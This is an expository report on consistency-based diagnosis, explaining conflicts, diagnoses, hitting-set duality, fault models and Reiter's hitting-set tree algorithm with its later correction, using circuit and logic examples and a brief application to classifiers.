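# Hitting-set duality between conflicts and diagnoses, and its use in auditing classifiers

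## Faulty circuits, conflicts and diagnoses

Model-based diagnosis is a method in artificial intelligence for finding the faulty parts of a system. It compares a description of how the system works when nothing is wrong with what the system actually did, and works out which parts could be responsible for the difference. The method produces conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working, and diagnoses, which are sets of parts whose failure would explain what happened. Hitting-set duality, a combinatorial relation between the two, lets anyone who has all the minimal conflicts compute all the minimal diagnoses, and vice versa. Researchers developed the method on electronic circuits and later applied the same relation to classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several classes. In a classifier, the "parts" are the features of the input.

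### A faulty full adder

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) explains the method using a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and outputs a sum and a carry digit. Its five gates are two exclusive-OR gates (X1 and X2), which output 1 when their inputs differ; two AND gates (A1 and A2); and an OR gate (O1). Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, a working adder outputs sum 0 and carry 1, because 1 + 0 + 1 is 2, or 10 in binary.

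| Gate | Inputs | Output if the gate is normal |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | first and second circuit inputs: 1, 0 | 1 |
| X2 | output of X1 and third circuit input: 1, 1 | 0 (the sum) |
| A1 | first and second circuit inputs: 1, 0 | 0 |
| A2 | third circuit input and output of X1: 1, 1 | 1 |
| O1 | outputs of A2 and A1: 1, 0 | 1 (the carry) |

Reiter supposes that a physical adder with these inputs outputs sum 1 and carry 0. Both digits are wrong, and the task is to find which gates could have caused the errors.

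He needs a list of components, a system description and an observation to put the task into logic. The components are a finite set of named parts that might fail, here the five gates. The system description (SD) is a set of logical sentences describing how each type of gate behaves, the type of each gate, which output connects to which input, and the rules of Boolean arithmetic. The observation (OBS) is another set of sentences, which for the adder gives the three input values and the two output values.

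The sentences about behaviour carry a condition. Reiter writes AB(x) for "component x is abnormal", a device he borrowed from John McCarthy's work on common-sense reasoning, and the sentence for and gates reads

ANDG(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → out(x) = and(in1(x), in2(x)).

If x is an AND gate and x is not abnormal, its output is the AND of its two inputs. SD contains no sentence about what an abnormal AND gate does, so such a gate may output anything, including the correct value.

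Now assume that all five gates are normal. X1 has inputs 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. X2 then has inputs 1 and 1, so it outputs 0. But OBS contains the sentence that X2 outputs 1, and one wire cannot carry both values. The carry digit leads to a contradiction of the same kind. In Reiter's notation, the set

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(X1), ¬AB(X2), ¬AB(A1), ¬AB(A2), ¬AB(O1)}

is inconsistent, meaning that its sentences cannot all be true together. SD and OBS are taken as given, so at least one of the five assumptions of normality is false. Diagnosis consists in withdrawing enough of them to make the set consistent again, and for that reason the approach goes by the name of consistency-based diagnosis.

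### The basic definitions

A *conflict* is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the system description and the observation. The adder's five gates form one, and so does the pair {X1, X2}, because the contradiction over the sum digit involved no other gate.

An output that matches its prediction can still help reveal a conflict. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, use a circuit in which three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, feed two adders. The upper adder sums the products from M1 and M2, and the lower adder sums those from M2 and M3. Each product should be 6, so both adders should output 12. The upper adder outputs 10, so the upper adder, M1 and M2 form a conflict. The lower adder outputs 12, as predicted, but this reading leads to a second conflict. If the upper adder and M1 are working, M2 must be outputting 4. If M3 is also working, it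 supplies 6, and a working lower adder would output 10, not 12. The two adders, M1 and M3 therefore cannot all be working.

A *diagnosis* is a set of components such that the observation is consistent with all the other components working normally. In the full adder, {X1} is a diagnosis. If X1 outputs 0 instead of 1, then X2 receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1, both AND gates output 0, and O1 outputs 0, which matches the readings. {X2} is not a diagnosis, because a fault in X2 would explain the wrong sum but not the wrong carry. A fault in O1 or A2 would explain the carry, so {X2, O1} and {X2, A2} are diagnoses.

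The literature uses the word "diagnosis" inconsistently. De Kleer and Williams write "candidate" for a diagnosis, and Reiter reserves "diagnosis" for the minimal ones. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) separates diagnoses from minimal diagnoses. From here on, this report uses "diagnosis" in the wider sense and adds "minimal" wherever the distinction matters.

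Of the 32 possible sets of gates in the adder, 22 are diagnoses in the wide sense: every set that contains X1, and every set that contains X2 together with A2 or O1. The set of all five gates qualifies, though it doesn't help a repairer. Reiter therefore adopts a principle of parsimony and conjectures no more faults than the observation requires. A set is *minimal* with respect to a property if no proper subset of it has the property, and *minimum* if no set with fewer elements has it. {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1} are all minimal diagnoses, because removing any gate leaves a set that is not a diagnosis, but only {X1} is minimum.

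Whether to look for minimal or minimum diagnoses depends on what one assumes. Reiter notes that engineers normally expect components to fail independently, which makes a single fault more likely than a double one and favours {X1}. This is a judgement about probabilities, and it is still logically possible that X2 and O1 have both burnt out. Someone who considers only minimum diagnoses will never check them.

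A property of sets is *monotone* if every superset of a set with the property also has it. Being a conflict is monotone because adding a gate to a conflict adds an assumption that the gate is normal, which cannot remove a contradiction. For example, {X1, X2, A1} is a conflict because {X1, X2} is. Being a diagnosis is also monotone in the adder, since a larger diagnosis leaves fewer gates assumed normal, and removing assumptions cannot create a contradiction. The minimal sets are therefore enough to represent each family, which consists of those sets and all their supersets. De Kleer and Williams call this representation central to the performance of their program.

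Monotonicity for diagnoses holds only if the system description leaves open how faulty components behave. De Kleer and colleagues show how it fails with two inverters in a row, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0 and the output is 1, where two working inverters would give 0. Either inverter alone could be faulty, or both could. Suppose the description also says that a broken inverter either always outputs 0 or passes its input through unchanged. If both are broken, the second must be passing through a 1 from the first. But the first has an input of 0, so it outputs 0 in either case. Each set with one inverter is therefore still a diagnosis, but the set with both is not.

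A *hitting set* for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with every set in the collection. For example, {b} and {a, c} are both minimal hitting sets for the collection containing {a, b} and {b, c}, but only {b} is minimum, or smallest. The set {a, b} is also a hitting set, but it is not minimal because a is unnecessary. Reiter's main theorem is that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

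Every check so far has tested whether SD and OBS are consistent with the assumption that certain components are normal. An *oracle call* is one such query to a solver or theorem prover. If X2, A1, A2 and O1 in the adder are assumed normal, a correct solver returns "consistent", which establishes that {X1} is a diagnosis. If only X1 and X2 are assumed normal, it returns "inconsistent", which establishes that {X1, X2} is a conflict.

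Reiter does not specify a solver, which could be a Boolean equation solver for switching circuits or a linear equation solver for linear electronic circuits. For the general case, he puts "algorithm" in scare quotes because no procedure can decide the consistency of every set of sentences in first-order logic, the language of his examples. Even where a solver always returns a result, he treats each call as requiring a great deal of computation. Testing every set of gates in the adder takes at most 32 calls, but each added component doubles that maximum, which exceeds a billion with 30 components.

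### Diagnosis without a record of faults

The reasoning about the adder used no experience of broken adders, whereas the expert systems that previously dominated automated diagnosis relied on experience. Reiter's example is MYCIN, a medical program built on rules of thumb collected from specialists. A rule in such a system might link a symptom to a set of components that were faulty in 90% of past cases. Such rules reflect the structure of the thing being diagnosed only weakly, if at all.

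Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, describes model-based systems as an answer to the limits of rule-based diagnosis, which he attributes to the kind of knowledge in the rules rather than their if-then format. The rules record which symptoms have gone with which faults, so somebody must have seen those faults first. No such record exists for a newly designed circuit or for a combination of failures that has never occurred before. The designer's drawing of a circuit, however, is available from the first day. Davis and Hamscher, in *Model-Based Reasoning*, express the underlying idea that knowing what a device was meant to do helps to explain why it broke down.

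One drawback of this independence is that the method can attribute faults only to components on its list. Reiter concedes that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are accidental connections between wires, because it needs a list, fixed in advance, of the things that might fail. The adder's list contains gates but no wires, so the method would misdiagnose a broken wire as a fault in a working gate.

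Consistency alone also doesn't rank the diagnoses. It leaves three minimal ones for the adder, even though an experienced technician might know that OR gates of this make fail often. De Kleer and Williams include some of that knowledge by giving each component a prior probability of failure. Their program uses these priors to compute the probability of each diagnosis, then proposes the measurement that should, on average, narrow down the diagnoses fastest. In the adder, the output of X1 is a good place to measure, because it must be 0 if X1 is the only faulty gate and 1 under either two-gate diagnosis.

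### Origins and later uses

The idea of a conflict came out of work on troubleshooting analogue electronics. De Kleer's *Local Methods for Localizing Faults in Electronic Circuits* (1976) describes a program that takes a few measurements and uses the voltage and current laws of individual components to infer values elsewhere in the circuit. Sometimes two chains of inference produce values for the same point, which de Kleer called a coincidence. Each chain assumes things about the components it passes through, so comparing the two values helps show which of those components may be faulty. The comparison was harder in practice because components have tolerances and meters have errors, so the program had to work with ranges of numbers. Reiter credits de Kleer's work from that year with the concept of a conflict set.

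In 1987, two consecutive papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* introduced the general theory. Reiter's paper supplied the definitions and proofs, and he showed that they extend beyond first-order logic to any logic with true-or-false sentences and the usual "and", "or" and "not". De Kleer and Williams presented a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine, which they tested on many digital circuits. Earlier model-based programs had mostly looked for a single faulty component. This makes diagnosis easy, because that component must belong to every conflict, so one can look for it by intersecting the conflicts. Both papers allowed for several faulty components at once. Reiter remarks that the two groups found the link between conflicts and diagnoses independently, and that de Kleer and Williams had argued for it from sound intuitions without formalising it.

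Later researchers applied diagnosis to components other than gates. In *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, Ignatiev, Morgado and colleagues list software fault localization, spreadsheet debugging and axiom pinpointing in description logics among the practical applications. The components can be statements in a program or formulas in a spreadsheet. Axiom pinpointing finds the axioms responsible for an unwanted consequence of an ontology, which is a collection of logical axioms about some domain.

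Debugging of this kind often looks for the fault in the description. An electrician trusts the circuit diagram and suspects the circuit, whereas a programmer with a failed test trusts the test's expected output and suspects the program, which is now the description. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the case of several failed tests with a six-gate benchmark circuit in which one gate is described as stuck at 0. The first of three observations, taken alone, has six minimal diagnoses. The stuck gate is the only single gate that is a diagnosis for all three observations.

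The components in the consistency test need not be physical. De Kleer and Williams counted processes and even steps in a logical inference among the possible constituents of a system. A classifier fits the scheme if one can write its rule for turning feature values into a class as a set of logical sentences. For a program that rejects a loan application, the assumption that a gate is normal becomes the assumption that a feature, such as the applicant's income, keeps the value it has in this application. The adder's odd readings become the supposition that the program accepts the application. If every feature keeps its value, that supposition contradicts the program's rule, just as the readings contradict the assumption that all five gates work. A solver can then find which features are enough to produce the contradiction on their own and which ones have to vary to remove it.

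## Why minimal conflicts and minimal diagnoses determine each other

For both circuits and classifiers, the link between conflicts and diagnoses comes from Reiter's main theorem (Theorem 4.4), by which the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. By Corollary 4.5, the minimal conflicts alone give the same minimal diagnoses, and there are usually far fewer of them. Both results derive diagnoses from conflicts. Reiter does not state the converse, but it follows from a general fact about finite sets.

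### From conflicts to diagnoses

The proof starts from the fact that a set of components is a diagnosis exactly when its complement, the set of all other components, is not a conflict. This is true because both definitions use the same consistency check. In the adder, for example, a solver can check the assumption that X1, A1 and O1 are normal for consistency. If the assumption is consistent, {X2, A2} is a diagnosis; otherwise, {X1, A1, O1} is a conflict.

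The complement of a set S is not a conflict exactly when S hits every conflict. To prove this, suppose S misses some conflict. Then the complement of S contains that conflict, so it is also a conflict, because every superset of a conflict is a conflict. Conversely, if the complement of S is a conflict, S misses it, because a set shares no element with its complement.

The diagnoses are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the conflicts, so the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, which is Theorem 4.4. The corollary follows because every conflict contains a minimal conflict, which can be found by removing components one at a time for as long as what remains is still a conflict. Any set that hits this minimal conflict also hits the original one, so hitting all the minimal conflicts is the same as hitting all the conflicts.

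Reiter's own proof is longer because he works with minimal diagnoses throughout. In it he shows that each component of a minimal diagnosis belongs to some conflict that contains no other member of the diagnosis. Otherwise the remaining components would hit every conflict, and the diagnosis would not be minimal. In the adder's diagnosis {X2, A2}, only X2 hits the conflict {X1, X2}, and only A2 hits the conflict {X1, A2, O1}.

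The theorem also covers two extreme cases. If the observation agrees with what a working system would do, there are no conflicts. Every set of components is then a hitting set because there is nothing to hit, and the only minimal one is the empty set, which means that no component need be faulty. If SD and OBS contradict each other even without assuming that any component is normal, the empty set is a conflict. No set can share an element with the empty set, so there is no diagnosis. An engineer who gets this result should look for a mistake in the description or the readings.

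"Hitting-set duality" means that each of two families consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. Rodler (2020), in *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search*, instead uses "duality property" for the rule about complements and lists the hitting-set relation separately.

### From diagnoses back to conflicts

The argument so far relied on only one fact about conflicts, namely that being a conflict is a monotone property. It therefore works for any monotone property P of the subsets of a finite set. Say that a set has the *dual* property if its complement lacks P. If P is "being a conflict", the dual property is "being a diagnosis". Three facts hold for every such P:

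1. The dual property is monotone. Enlarging a set shrinks its complement, and a set that lacks a monotone property cannot gain it by shrinking.
2. The sets with the dual property are exactly the hitting sets of the minimal sets with P. The proof is the one just given for conflicts and diagnoses.
3. The dual of the dual is P itself. A set has the dual of the dual if its complement lacks the dual property, and the complement lacks the dual property exactly when the set itself has P.

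The dual property is monotone, so fact 2 applies to it as well as to P. By fact 3, the sets with P are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the minimal sets with the dual property. If we take the minimal sets on each side and let P be "being a conflict", we get the missing converse, that the minimal conflicts are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal diagnoses.

If MHS(F) stands for the collection of minimal hitting sets of a collection F, the two directions are

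MHS(minimal conflicts) = minimal diagnoses

MHS(minimal diagnoses) = minimal conflicts.

Together they are an instance of an identity that holds for every finite collection F of finite sets:

MHS(MHS(F)) = the minimal members of F.

To derive the identity, let P be the property of containing some member of F. P is monotone, and the minimal sets with P are the minimal members of F. For example, suppose F contains {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Its minimal hitting sets are {b} and {a, c}, and the minimal hitting sets of those two are {a, b} and {b, c}. The set {a, b, c} is missing because it contains a smaller member of F. In combinatorics, hitting sets are also called transversals, and the identity is associated with Claude Berge, who developed the theory of such collections of sets.

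A component belongs to some minimal conflict exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis. A minimal hitting set never contains an element that is absent from all the sets it has to hit, because that element would be redundant. Each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so both use the same components. In the adder these are X1, X2, A2 and O1. The AND gate A1 appears in neither family, so the readings give no reason to suspect it. This does not prove that A1 works, since {X1, A1} is still a diagnosis, though not a minimal one.

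Converting in either direction requires a complete list of the minimal conflicts or minimal diagnoses. For example, if we have found only the conflict {X1, X2}, its minimal hitting sets are {X1} and {X2}, but {X2} is not a diagnosis. Even with a complete list, the conversion can be slow because the resulting list can be exponentially longer than the original.

### The adder in both directions

The adder's two minimal conflicts are {X1, X2}, which comes from the wrong sum, and {X1, A2, O1}, which comes from the wrong carry. If X1 is normal, it outputs 1. A2 then has two inputs of 1, so if it is normal, it also outputs 1. O1 is an OR gate, so if it is normal, that input makes the carry 1 whatever its other input is. The observed carry is 0, so X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be normal. O1's other input comes from A1, so the contradiction does not depend on A1.

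The minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of these conflicts. X1 belongs to both conflicts, so {X1} is a hitting set on its own. A hitting set without X1 must contain X2 to hit {X1, X2}, and either A2 or O1 to hit {X1, A2, O1}. The three minimal diagnoses are therefore {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

In the other direction, a set that hits all three diagnoses must contain X1, because {X1} has no other element. It must also hit {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, so it must contain either X2 or both A2 and O1. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, which are the two original conflicts.

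Boolean algebra gives the same results. In de Kleer and colleagues' formulation, each conflict is a statement that at least one of its components is abnormal. If X1 is short for "X1 is abnormal", and likewise for the other gates, the two conflicts together state

(X1 or X2) and (X1 or A2 or O1).

Multiplying out the brackets gives six combinations, such as "X1 and A2" and "X2 and A2". Three of them contain X1 together with another gate, and they are redundant because X1 alone is also a combination. What remains is

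X1 or (X2 and A2) or (X2 and O1),

which lists the minimal diagnoses. Passing from conflicts to diagnoses thus amounts to rewriting an "and" of "or"s as an "or" of "and"s.

The rule about complements pairs each diagnosis with a set that is not a conflict. The adder has 32 sets of components and 22 diagnoses, so 32 − 22 = 10 of the sets are conflicts. A direct count gives the same total, since eight sets contain {X1, X2}, four contain {X1, A2, O1}, and two contain both, which makes 8 + 4 − 2 = 10. Reiter gives 12, apparently because he counted the two shared sets twice.

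### Unsatisfiable subsets and correction subsets

In constraint solving, suppose a set of constraints cannot all hold at once. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) is a minimal subset whose constraints cannot all hold. A *minimal correction subset* (MCS) is a minimal subset whose removal leaves constraints that can all hold. If constraints replace assumptions of normality, an MUS is a minimal conflict and an MCS is a minimal diagnosis, so the MUSes are the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes, and vice versa.

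Suppose a host has four notes about a party:

1. Ann is coming.
2. Ann is not coming.
3. If Ann comes, Bob comes.
4. Bob is not coming.

The MUSes are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and the MCSes are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. These match the adder's minimal conflicts and minimal diagnoses, with notes 1, 2, 3 and 4 replacing X1, X2, A2 and O1. The duality depends only on which sets overlap, so it holds for notes as well as gates.

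Removing an MCS leaves a consistent set of constraints, and adding back any removed constraint would cause a contradiction. In the party example, the remaining sets are {2, 3, 4}, {1, 4} and {1, 3}. Birnbaum and Lozinskii, in *Consistent subsets of inconsistent systems* (2003), call these maximally consistent subsets and present algorithms for finding all or the major ones in an inconsistent set of clauses. They want to reason from knowledge that contains errors, and they argue that a maximally consistent subset keeps much of the sound information. The complements of all these subsets are the MCSes, and the minimal hitting sets of the MCSes are the MUSes. Birnbaum and Lozinskii also study extensions of MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The clauses that a MAX-SAT solution leaves unsatisfied form a smallest MCS, which in the example is {1}.

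The failure need not be a contradiction. Rodler gives an example with five rules that are consistent with one another but have an unwanted consequence:

1. If A, then not B.
2. If A, then B.
3. If A, then not C.
4. If B, then C.
5. If A, then B or C.

Together the rules imply that A is false, and we stipulate that correct rules must not imply this. Adding rules never removes a consequence, so implying that A is false is a monotone property and the theorem applies. The minimal conflicts are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. The minimal diagnoses are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 5}.

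We can recover the conflicts by finding the minimal hitting sets of these diagnoses. A hitting set that contains rule 1 must still hit {2, 3} and {2, 5}, so it needs either rule 2 or both rules 3 and 5. A hitting set without rule 1 needs rules 3 and 4 to hit {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and then rule 2 or rule 5 to hit {2, 5}. The four resulting sets, {1, 2}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, are the minimal conflicts.

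### What fault models change

The proofs above use a definition of diagnosis that doesn't assume whether the members of the set are broken or working. Reiter uses a stricter definition, as do de Kleer and colleagues. It requires the result to still be consistent with SD and OBS when every member is also asserted to be abnormal. The two definitions agree for the adder, because its SD does not restrict what an abnormal gate does.

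The definitions can give different diagnoses when SD contains a *fault model*, a set of sentences that restrict what a broken component can do. For example, the two inverters described earlier cannot both be broken, so the set containing both is a diagnosis only under the looser definition, which allows one of them to be working.

For minimal diagnoses, however, the two definitions agree. Suppose S is minimal under the looser definition, and take any state of the system that fits SD and OBS with the components outside S normal. If some member of S were also normal in that state, S without that member would still be a diagnosis, and S would not be minimal. Every member of S is therefore abnormal in that state, so S is also a diagnosis under the stricter definition, which asserts that they are abnormal. Every diagnosis under the stricter definition is also one under the looser definition, so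 the minimal diagnoses are the same under both. Theorem 4.4 and its converse therefore hold with fault models too.

With a fault model, though, the minimal diagnoses may no longer describe all the diagnoses in the stricter sense. In De Kleer and Williams' circuit of three multipliers and two adders, the minimal diagnoses are the upper adder alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with the lower adder. Without fault models, these four sets and their supersets make up 27 of the 32 possible sets. In a version considered by De Kleer and colleagues, where a broken component always gives a wrong result, the minimal diagnoses stay the same, but only 18 sets are still diagnoses. For example, {M1, M2} is no longer a diagnosis. If M3 and the lower adder work, the lower adder's reading of 12 means that M2 output 6, the correct product, so M2 cannot be broken.

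The loss can occur even when the circuit's output is correct. For example, suppose two inverters in series have input 0 and output 0, as they should. If a broken inverter again always gives the wrong output, the empty set is a diagnosis, and so is the set of both inverters, because the two errors cancel out. A set containing just one of the inverters is not a diagnosis, because a single error would make the final output 1.

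Such fault models create what de Kleer and colleagues call *non-positive* conflicts, which can include the claim that a component is normal. For the inverters that cannot both be broken, the additional conflict is "the first is normal or the second is normal". An ordinary conflict is *positive*, meaning that it states only that at least one of its components is abnormal. Theorem 3 of de Kleer and colleagues states that the minimal diagnoses depend only on the positive minimal conflicts, so the non-positive conflicts cannot be inferred from the minimal diagnoses. For example, adding fault models to the multiplier circuit creates three non-positive conflicts but leaves its four minimal diagnoses unchanged. Their Theorem 4 states that every superset of a minimal diagnosis is a diagnosis exactly when all the minimal conflicts are positive.

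Nyberg's *A Generalization of the GDE Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Behavioral Modes* gives an example with four components, a, b, c and d. A fault model shows that a cannot be faulty, and another conflict shows that b must be faulty. The only minimal diagnosis is {b}. Of its eight supersets, counting {b} itself, the four that contain a are not diagnoses.

De Kleer and colleagues propose replacing minimal diagnoses with *kernel diagnoses*. A kernel diagnosis marks no more components than necessary as abnormal or normal, and leaves the rest open because their state makes no difference. One can compute kernel diagnoses by multiplying out the conflicts as before, now including the non-positive ones, and deleting any combination in which the same component is both normal and abnormal. For the inverters that cannot both be broken, this leaves "first abnormal, second normal" and "first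 normal, second abnormal". Together, the kernel diagnoses describe every diagnosis, but there can be exponentially more kernel diagnoses than diagnoses.

Another option is to keep the fault models but allow for unforeseen faults. De Kleer and Williams did this in Sherlock, which came after their General Diagnostic Engine. In addition to the failures the designer has listed, each component has an "unknown" failure mode with a very small probability. Because any broken component could be failing in the unknown way, every superset of a diagnosis is logically possible, and the minimal diagnoses again describe all the others. The fault models then affect only how probable each diagnosis is.

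Some applications distinguish several kinds of fault in each component. Nyberg's *A Generalized Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* describes the electrical drivers of six fuel injectors in an engine. Each driver is in one of eight modes, such as working normally or short-circuited to ground, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible states. Five failed tests leave 31,960 of those states as diagnoses. Nyberg ranks the modes of each driver, with normal operation first and an unknown fault last, and finds 27 diagnoses that no other diagnosis outranks. If each component had only two modes, normal and faulty, the diagnoses that no other outranks would be the minimal diagnoses.

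Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux extended conflicts to hypotheses that are not sets of components. In a system that changes through a series of events, a hypothesis may specify how many times each fault occurred, or the order in which the faults occurred. A conflict is then a set of properties that no hypothesis consistent with the observation can have all at once. Reiter's conflicts are the special case in which each property has the form "this component is normal".

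## Computing diagnoses with a hitting-set tree

The calculations so far started from a complete list of minimal conflicts, but an engineer with a faulty circuit has only a description of it, some readings and a theorem prover. One option is to test sets of components directly, smallest first, skipping any set that contains a diagnosis already found. For the adder this takes 13 prover calls, 10 for the sets that are not diagnoses and three for the minimal diagnoses. Reiter considers this too inefficient for systems with many components. He proposes a search that uses conflicts to decide which sets to test, and records it in a *hitting-set tree*, or HS-tree. This search needs only five prover calls for the adder.

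### How the tree grows

Each node of the tree stands for a set of components that the algorithm provisionally treats as faulty, starting with the empty set at the root. At each node, the algorithm uses the prover to look for a conflict among the remaining components. If the prover finds one, the algorithm labels the node with that conflict and draws an edge to a new node for each component in it. The new node's set is its parent's set plus the component on the edge, so it contains the components on the path from the root. If the remaining components contain no conflict, the node's set is a diagnosis, and the algorithm marks the node with a tick and adds nothing below it.

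The tree reaches every minimal diagnosis. Given a minimal diagnosis D, we can walk down from the root along edges whose components belong to D, because D hits every conflict. Each step adds another member of D, so the walk must end at a ticked node. The set at that node is a diagnosis contained in D, so it must be D, since D is minimal.

Reiter's algorithm calls the prover only when a node in the tree needs a conflict. He first considers having the prover list all the conflicts before the search begins, but it would derive the same conflict repeatedly, because many different proofs of a contradiction rest on the same assumptions of normality. Before each call, the algorithm checks whether a conflict it already has shares no component with the node's set, and if so, it reuses that conflict as the label. No call returns the same conflict as an earlier call, or a superset of it, because the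 algorithm would have reused the earlier conflict instead.

When the prover finds a contradiction, it must also report which assumptions of normality the proof used, since those form the conflict. The prover doesn't have to reason about circuits. *Trust a Few* (2026) uses a verifier for security protocols instead. The loop finds possible attacks on the protocol one counterexample at a time, without a list written beforehand, and minimal hitting sets give the minimal ways to stop them all.

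### Pruning the tree

Reiter's algorithm works breadth-first, finishing each level of the tree before it starts the next. It also applies three pruning rules:

1. If a node's set contains the set of a ticked node, close it, which means neither calling the prover nor adding edges below it. Any other diagnosis found there would not be minimal.
2. If a node's set equals that of a node already in the tree, close it. Choosing X2 and then A2 gives the same set as choosing A2 and then X2, so one of the two nodes is enough.
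3. If the prover returns a conflict that is a proper subset of an earlier label, the smaller conflict could have served as that label. Delete the edges for the surplus components, together with everything below them.

The five-call run for the adder uses only the first rule.

| Node's set | Components assumed normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| empty | X1, X2, A1, A2, O1 | conflict {X1, X2} |
| {X1} | X2, A1, A2, O1 | consistent, so a diagnosis |
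| {X2} | X1, A1, A2, O1 | conflict {X1, A2, O1} |
| {X2, X1} | no call | closed, because it contains {X1} |
| {X2, A2} | X1, A1, O1 | consistent, so a diagnosis |
| {X2, O1} | X1, A1, A2 | consistent, so a diagnosis |

In another run that Reiter describes, the prover starts with the conflict {X1, A1, A2, O1}, which is not minimal because A1 is unnecessary. The root now has four edges. The node for X1 gets a tick, and the node for A1 gets the conflict {X1, X2}, which the algorithm reuses for A2 and O1. On the next level, the prover examines {A1, X2} and returns {X1, A2, O1}. This is a proper subset of the root's label, so the third rule deletes the edge for A1. Two more calls confirm {A2, X2} and {O1, X2} as diagnoses, for a total of six calls. Five would have been enough if the prover had returned {X1, A2, O1} at the start, because it would not have needed a separate call to find that conflict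 later.

If the prover returns only minimal conflicts, a complete search calls it once for each minimal conflict and once for each minimal diagnosis, regardless of which conflict it returns first. For the adder, that is 2 + 3 = 5 calls. Each call produces a new minimal conflict or a new minimal diagnosis, and a finished tree contains all of both. No minimal conflict can be missing, because the ticked sets are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts in the tree, and by the duality, an incomplete collection of minimal conflicts would have different minimal hitting sets. This counts only calls to the prover, which may need several consistency checks to make one conflict minimal.

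### Diagnoses in order of size

Reiter gives the root level 0, so a node at level k has k components in its set. Because the search is breadth-first, it finds all the minimal diagnoses with one component before any with two, and so on. Stopping the search after level k gives every minimal diagnosis with at most k components.

A search stopped after level k may miss larger minimal diagnoses. If the prover returned a conflict for a node at level k, the edges below that node may lead to more diagnoses or only to nodes that the algorithm would close. The list is certain to be complete only if there is no such node. For the adder, stopping after level 1 yields {X1} and leaves the node for X2 unfinished, with two double faults below it.

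Reiter suggests a limit of this kind when faults in more than k components are highly improbable. If the limit turns out to be too low, little work is wasted, because the search can continue from the tree it has already built, as *On the Practical Performance of Minimal Hitting Set Algorithms* (Pill, Quaritsch and Wotawa, 2016) points out.

### The error in the pruning rules

The published algorithm can lose diagnoses. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, demonstrate this with the conflicts {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}. Only {b} and {a, c} are minimal, so the minimal diagnoses are {a, b} and {b, c}. Suppose that the search runs as follows:

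- The root gets the label {a, b}. Below it, the node for a gets {b, c}, and the node for b gets {a, c}.
- On level 2, the path a–b gives the set {a, b}, which gets a tick. The path a–c gives {a, c}, which gets the label {b, d}. The path b–a gives {a, b} again, so the algorithm closes that node. The path b–c gives {b, c}, which gets a tick.
- On level 3, the algorithm closes the node at the end of a–c–b, because its set contains {a, b}. For the path a–c–d, the prover returns {b}.

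The conflict {b} is a proper subset of the root's label, so the third rule deletes the root's edge for a and everything below it, including the ticked node for {a, b}. The tree had another node for the same set, at the end of the path b–a, but the algorithm had closed it because the ticked node already represented that set. The only diagnosis left is {b, c}, and an engineer relying on it would miss the possibility that a is faulty and c is sound.

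Each rule is reasonable on its own. Closing a node is safe as long as the node that makes it redundant survives, and deleting an edge is safe as long as no closed node elsewhere depends on a node below that edge. In Reiter's six-call run for the adder, no other part of the tree depended on the deleted branch, so the error did not appear.

Greiner and colleagues replace the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have several parents but no path leads back to its starting point. If a node for a set already exists, the algorithm draws an edge to it instead of creating a duplicate and closing it. In the example, the node for {a, b} then has two parents, one reached through a and the other through b. When the algorithm obtains the conflict {b}, it deletes the root's edge for a and removes only the nodes that have no other connection to the root. The node for {a, b} stays, and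 the search returns both diagnoses.

The correction also states that a pruned node must take the smaller conflict as its new label. Reiter mentions this in his text but leaves it out of the algorithm. For example, suppose the conflicts are {a, b}, {a} and {b}, and the root is labeled {a, b}. Finding the conflict {b} removes the root's edge for a. If the root keeps its old label, finding {a} then removes the edge for b, and the search ends with no diagnosis. If the root's label changes to {b}, the edge for b remains and leads to the correct diagnosis, {a, b}.

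Greiner and colleagues prove that their algorithm, HS-DAG, finds all the minimal hitting sets and no others. Pruning cannot lose a solution because it leaves the graph that the search would have built if the smaller conflict had come first.

These problems cannot arise when every returned conflict is minimal. The third rule applies only if one returned conflict is a proper subset of another, and no minimal conflict contains another. The algorithm therefore never deletes an edge, and whatever justified closing a node stays in the tree. Reiter had already observed that no edge is redundant in this case and that the algorithm could be simpler. In *Parallelized Hitting Set Computation for Model-Based Diagnosis*, Jannach, Schmitz and Shchekotykhin (2015) build the tree without the third rule, using QuickXplain, a procedure that returns only minimal conflicts.

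### Saving time and memory

The prover usually takes most of the running time, and a sequential search has to wait while it works on each node. Jannach and colleagues spread the nodes over several processor threads. Their level-wise version handles all the nodes of one level in parallel and waits for the slowest before starting the next level. It keeps the breadth-first order, so each diagnosis it finds is minimal. Their fully parallel version starts work on each node as soon as it is created. This avoids the waiting but gives up the order, so the search may finish checking {X2, X1} before {X1} and have to delete the larger set later. A complete run still ends with the right list. If the user stops at the first diagnosis, that diagnosis may contain unnecessary components, which a further procedure can remove.

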